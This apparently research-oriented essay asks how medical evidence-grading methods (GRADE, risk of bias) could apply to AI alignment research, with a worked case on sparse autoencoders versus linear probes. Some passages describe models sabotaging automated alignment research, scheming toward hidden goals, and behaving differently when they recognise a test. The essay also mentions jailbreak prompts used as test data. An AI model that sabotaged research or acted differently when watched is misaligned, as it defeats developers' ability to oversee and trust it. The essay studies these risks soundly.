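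Code that pools all nine papers already does much better than the display because it accounts for the large trial's precision, but it counts one small trial four times. Grouping the papers corrects this and returns the estimate to its original value.

The design multiplier is 0.90 for all six trials, so it cancels out. If the large study were a cohort study, the multiplier would raise the fixed-effect estimate from 0.125 to 0.14, closer to the results of the small trials, even though they are the flawed ones.

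Once the code accounts for the shared questionnaire, the intervals in both analyses include zero. But the correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, so a real tool would need to test other values.

The last row uses the rule from Core GRADE. In the fixed-effect analysis, the small trials carry only 6% of the weight and disagree with the large one, so the code drops them. In the random-effects analysis, they carry 56%, which falls between the two cut-offs that Guyatt and colleagues mention. The tool would pool all the trials and report 0.30 with a warning if the cut-off were 55%, but it would report 0.05 if the cut-off were 65%. The tool's designers should therefore choose the statistical model and the cut-off before they see the results.

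If only an effect of at least 0.2 would matter to patients, the large trial's interval rules out an important benefit. Provided reviewers find no other reason to lower the certainty, the tool could report that the treatment has little or no effect. The paper-counting display shows 89% in favour, which suggests that the treatment works.

Reversing the risk-of-bias ratings can distort the result far more than grouping the papers incorrectly. Failing to group the papers raises the fixed-effect estimate by only about 0.03, and wrongly merging all five small trials into one study lowers it from 0.125 to 0.07. With the ratings reversed, the tool would drop the large trial in the random-effects analysis, where it carries only 44% of the weight, and report 0.50 instead of 0.05 or 0.30. In the fixed-effect analysis, where the large trial carries 94%, the tool would pool everything and report 0.08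 with a warning. Two trained reviewers often disagree about these ratings, and the language models tested so far have generally done no better.

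## Can the literature on AI alignment be weighed in the same way?

Medical reviewers share rules for rating evidence, even though they often disagree about the ratings. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend and to check whether they do, have no such rules. Their work ranges from experiments on existing models to arguments about systems that nobody has built. Several groups nevertheless want AI to search and summarise this research, and eventually to do much of it, because they expect the work to be urgent and think there will be too few people to do it.

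### Proposals to automate the work

In 2022, Ought, a non-profit laboratory, made an early case for its research assistant, Elicit. Ought wanted to supervise each step of the reasoning rather than the final answer, because nobody can check reasoning about the distant future against outcomes. To decide whether a study was double-blind, for example, Elicit would check whether the patients were blinded, then whether there was a placebo, and finally whether a given paragraph mentioned one. These steps resemble the signalling questions in RoB 2.

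In a public question session, Ought said that researchers spent much of their time on questions about the strength of evidence. Ought's tool Elicit displayed citation counts but did not rank papers by them, and it looked for papers that reached a different conclusion from the one the user was reading. Ought also planned to have Elicit assess how robust a study's methods were.

Citations could still affect the results in another way. According to an OECD chapter, Elicit could follow the references in papers a user had selected and find later papers that cited them. Suppose 10% of the papers on a topic cite a famous paper and 1% cite an obscure one. If a user selects five papers at random, their references will include the famous paper 41% of the time and the obscure one 5% of the time.

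Elicit was also a poor fit for alignment at first. According to *The Plan for Elicit* (2022), it worked best for questions about how one thing affects another, such as those clinical trials answer. One commenter had almost stopped using it for alignment because it did not seem to cover the two forums where much of that work appears.

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) set out to map this scattered literature. They collected 707 preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, along with blogs, talks and other material. They also built prototype tools to search, compare and summarise this material, and trained a classifier to find papers they had missed. The classifier estimates whether a paper resembles alignment research but does not assess whether the paper is sound.

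Their data show why counting articles would be risky here. They sorted the preprints and posts into five clusters. The largest, on conceptual foundations, had 988 articles, and its five most prolific authors had 444 author credits between them. A tool that counted articles in this cluster would largely measure how often a few people write.

Later proposals go beyond searching and summarising. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that AI should do alignment research at the level of top human experts, since human researchers may be too slow to keep up with AI development. He considers evaluation a central obstacle. He is fairly optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and less so about conceptual research, which they have to judge by thinking it through. His main concern is how to tell good research from bad, rather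 than how to combine many conflicting results.

Anthropic has written about relying substantially on automated alignment research and wants to address the risk that models would sabotage that research. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once it can improve itself.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the fullest treatment of the problem of weighing evidence. It considers a developer that must decide whether its next model is scheming, that is, pursuing a hidden goal. AI agents have written ten papers, each with evidence that the model is not scheming. If all ten rest on the same assumption about how models behave, treating them as independent makes the developer far too confident,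 even if no single paper contains a mistake.

Some invented numbers show how far. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 20%, and each paper halves the odds if the shared assumption is right. Ten papers then divide the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose that after all ten papers there is still a 20% chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case the papers are uninformative. The chance of scheming is then

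0.8 × 0.02% + 0.2 × 20% = 4%,

about 160 times as high. Another hundred papers with the same assumption would leave it at 4%, unless they also tested the assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make this problem worse. Agents trained in the same way may share errors, and they can produce more papers than anyone can check for hidden connections. A developer could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

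### How the evidence differs from medicine

Alignment researchers seldom register their experiments in advance, as medical researchers often do with trials, so a reviewer can't tell how many versions they tried or how many projects they abandoned.

Much of the work also never becomes a paper. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear there and applied work in preprints. A tool that reads only papers will therefore miss much of the theory, but a tool that treats every post as a study will give brief speculation the same weight as a year of experiments.

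A few laboratories supply many of the models and tools that others study, so separate teams can share a flaw without knowing it. The models also change quickly. A 1980s aspirin trial tested the same molecule that pharmacies sell today, but an experiment on a language model may have tested a system that its developer replaced within months.

The biggest difference is that alignment researchers often cannot measure the outcome they care about. They can't safely give a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm, so they use stand-ins such as honesty tests, or experiments on weaker models trained to misbehave. In most sciences, later results expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this may not happen in alignment, because a developer could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

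### Translating the GRADE domains

GRADE's five reasons to rate evidence down all have counterparts in experiments on AI models.

| Reason to rate down | Medical example | Counterpart in alignment research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of bias | Patients know which treatment they received | Test questions leaked into the training data, or the new method got more tuning than its rival |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree for no known reason | A method works on one family of models and fails on another |
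| Indirectness | The trial measured a blood marker instead of heart attacks | The experiment used an old or small model, or a test that stands in for real behaviour |
| Imprecision | Few patients had the outcome | The researchers trained the model only once or twice |
| Publication bias | A company never published its failed trials | A team dropped a method that did not work and moved on |

Blinding has an especially close counterpart, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that names its test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human reviewer might not think to look for such a clue.

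Imprecision is easy to underestimate because researchers can run thousands of prompts cheaply. Suppose a team trains a model five times and gives each version 1,000 prompts. The average failure rate is 20%, but it varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Treating the 5,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of about 0.6 points. Allowing for the variation between runs gives

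√((5² + 1.3²) / 5) = 2.3 points,

where 1.3 is the standard error within a single run. The correct interval is about four times as wide. Using more prompts would barely narrow it, but training the model more times would.

If the question is how a future, more capable model will behave in the world, nearly every existing experiment should lose a level or two for indirectness. The ratings would then cluster at the bottom of the scale and barely distinguish careful work from careless work. A reviewer can avoid this by first grading a narrower claim, such as whether a method detects lies in current models, and then separately judging how well the result applies to future models.

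Conceptual arguments need a different kind of check because they have no data for a flawed method to distort. A reviewer can list the premises, check whether the conclusion follows from them, and grade the premises that experiments can test. If an argument needs five independent premises and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, though the conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Forty posts that repeat the argument count as one argument, just as ten papers from one trial count as one study, but a post that gives a new reason to believe a premise adds support.

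### Existing attempts in machine learning

Machine learning has some checklists that could help, such as REFORMS, which Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024 for scientific studies that use machine learning. Its 32 questions cover topics including data leakage, uncertainty and how far the results generalise. It prompts authors to report what a reviewer needs to know but doesn't turn the answers into a rating.

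Mai, Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, went further in a review of 2,289 studies on AI routing, which means choosing which part of a model, which model or which agent should handle a task. Routing is not an alignment topic, but the studies have many of the same weaknesses. Finding no standard risk-of-bias tool for papers on machine-learning methods, the team built one. It has six domains:

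- whether the baselines (the rival methods used for comparison) were fair
- whether the results held across repeated runs
- whether the authors reported both quality and cost
- whether the routing itself caused the improvement
- whether the test data were free of leakage
- whether others could reproduce the work

Fixed rules turn the answers to a few questions into a judgement for each domain. Of the 2,184 studies with an empirical comparison, the team rated 51% at low risk of bias overall and 38% at high risk.

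That overall rating is too generous, because it uses only the domains on baselines, reporting and cause. Three-quarters of the studies did not report repeated runs or any measure of variation for their main comparisons. If that alone ruled out a low-risk rating, at most 25% of the studies could have received one, instead of the 51% that did. The team also found that 95% of the studies built on pretrained language models did not address whether the test data had leaked into the training data.

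Two raters using the tool on 48 studies agreed on the overall judgement at a kappa of 0.66, compared with the 0.16 that Minozzi and colleagues found for RoB 2. However, Mai and colleagues elsewhere describe the pilot's ratings as "independent automated evaluations". If both raters were AI systems, their agreement shows that the tool gives stable results, but not that human experts would agree with those results.

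Mai and colleagues then adapted GRADE to rate the certainty of their findings. One finding was that, across 20 families of methods, claims of lower computing requirements were less common where claims of better quality were more common (a correlation of −0.54). The correlation shrank to −0.13 in studies from named journals and conferences. The team concluded that the pattern mostly reflected which baselines each community preferred, and rated its certainty very low. A tool that only summarised what the 2,289 papers claimed would probably have reported the pattern as a finding.

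The review also shows how much a certainty rating depends on its starting level. Its text says that comparisons between methods start at low certainty, but the note to its ratings table says they start at high. The best-supported comparison was rated low after concerns about risk of bias and indirectness. That is consistent with starting at high and losing two levels. If it had started at low, it would have fallen to very low.

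GRADE's rule is hard to apply here because alignment studies don't divide neatly into randomised and non-randomised. Researchers who run two methods on the same model and data have more control than a doctor running a trial, which is a reason to start their studies at high certainty. But they choose the baseline and know which method they hope will win. It seems better to count those problems under risk of bias, where a careful team can avoid the penalty, than to lower the starting level for everyone.

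Peer review is also an unreliable proxy for quality. Studies in named journals and conferences reported better quality than their baselines 78.8% of the time, compared with 73.5% for preprints. The difference is small but consistent with these venues favouring positive results. A tool that kept only peer-reviewed papers could therefore add to publication bias.

### Do sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks?

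Sparse autoencoders make a good test case because they attracted a great deal of research before anyone had compared them thoroughly with simpler methods. As a language model reads a word, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, x, that is hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. The b is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately while keeping nearly all the f values at zero. Researchers hope that each feature will then match an idea people can recognise, such as deception or a programming language.

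*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which discusses one of the main comparisons, describes autoencoders as the hot topic in research on how models work inside. A tool that judged the method by its volume of research would find plenty of interest in it. But *Takeaways* also says that relatively few studies had rigorously tested autoencoders against standard baselines. Most used indirect measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder reproduced the model's activity.

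Those measures may be weak evidence that the features are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs tested recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, even though the three designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Real models may differ from artificial data, but the result means that many papers reporting accurate reconstruction could add very little evidence that autoencoders are useful.

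Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in the method and tested it on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). Some of the requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The team's baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in x by a learned weight and adds up the results. They trained both methods on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from new datasets and with new jailbreaks.

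The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of request. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it was given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost useful information.

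The comparison had one bias in favour of the linear probe. The autoencoders had helped the team notice accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and the team removed these before the test. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to rely on them.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on many more datasets and under four difficult conditions: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. On average, the autoencoder classifiers did worse than ordinary logistic regression in all four. They sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods gave no consistent improvement. Simple methods also achieved similar results where autoencoders had first looked promising, such as in finding flaws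 in datasets.

Other work reports better results for autoencoders as classifiers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that these findings need not conflict, because the studies used different baselines and combined information across words in different ways. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, part of the autoencoders' apparent advantage disappeared once the linear probe could also use every word in the text.

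The evidence is less consistent on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Smith and colleagues cite a negative result from Wu and colleagues (2025), who found on their benchmark, AxBench, that simple baselines steered models better than autoencoders. But Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) reported that autoencoders are good for steering if researchers select the right features, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

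The question "Do sparse autoencoders help?" is therefore too broad to grade. Under GRADE, reviewers rate each outcome separately, and they could do the same here. The ratings below start at "high" for comparisons on the same model and data.

| Question | Evidence | Levels lost | Certainty and conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do they detect known concepts better than simple probes? | Two teams found that they generally do not | 1 for older, fairly small models | Moderate: they probably do not |
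| Do they steer models better than simple methods? | Results point in both directions | 2 for inconsistency, 1 for older models | Very low: very uncertain |
| Do they reveal unexpected problems better than simple methods? | One team found them helpful, and another matched them with simple methods | 1 for possible hindsight, 1 for few comparisons, 1 for older models | Very low: very uncertain |

Hindsight could affect the last question because researchers can find a flaw more easily with a simple method once they know it is there. Smith and colleagues also remained most hopeful about autoencoders on this question.

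A stricter reviewer could lower the first rating because both teams used Gemma 2 and autoencoders from the same DeepMind collection, so their results are not fully independent, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated some of their work on a Llama model. If all comparisons started with a rating of low, all three ratings would be very low, and a reader couldn't tell that the first question has a much clearer answer than the others.

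A tool also needs to cover sources other than papers. Smith and colleagues published their results as an informal post because they did not think the material suited a paper, so a tool limited to journals and preprints would have missed one of the most informative negative results on the subject.

### Should a young field grade its evidence?

The main objection to grading is that it could cause new ideas to be overlooked. Any idea starts with little evidence, and the first experiments are usually small and use whatever model is available. A research tool that ranked ideas by certainty would favour older ones that researchers had had time to test. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the field's exploratory state may be a strength because it keeps researchers from settling on one approach too soon. Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell whether a flaw in autoencoders was fundamental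 or fixable, so a low grade today may not predict well how useful the method could become.

But a tool that doesn't grade evidence will still tend to put whatever researchers publish most at the top of its answer. Smith and colleagues suspected that their field had invested too much in autoencoders. Mai and colleagues found a similar risk in routing. Studies of one approach, which assigns tasks to agents by fixed rules, rose from 2 one year to 45 the next, and 58% of the studies of this approach were at high risk of bias. A tool asked for the most active area of research would send a newcomer towards some of the weakest evidence.

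Part of this dispute goes away if a tool separates how likely a claim is to be true from how useful it would be to test it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that autoencoders detect known concepts better than simple probes, and a 30% chance that some untested method does. If the two methods would be equally valuable if they worked, and the experiments cost the same, the untested method is the better one to study because it is three times as likely to succeed, even though it has no evidence behind it yet. The tool should label it "untested" so that readers don't confuse it with an idea that has done badly in tests.

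*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* makes a similar distinction. It treats continued work on a more ambitious version of autoencoders as reasonable, but separates that from believing that the current ones work well. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that the DeepMind team now favours work it can test on current models through tasks connected to a specific safety goal. That rule guards against fashionable methods that never prove useful, but it could also exclude ideas that will matter only for future models.

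Labels may not be enough to protect new ideas, because a hurried funder could treat "untested" as a reason to reject a proposal. How much this matters depends on what people use the grades for. Another team can still pursue an idea that one laboratory wrongly dismisses, but a laboratory that wrongly accepts weak evidence of a model's safety may release a dangerous model. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence for claims that a model is safe and to accept weaker evidence as grounds for investigating a possible danger.
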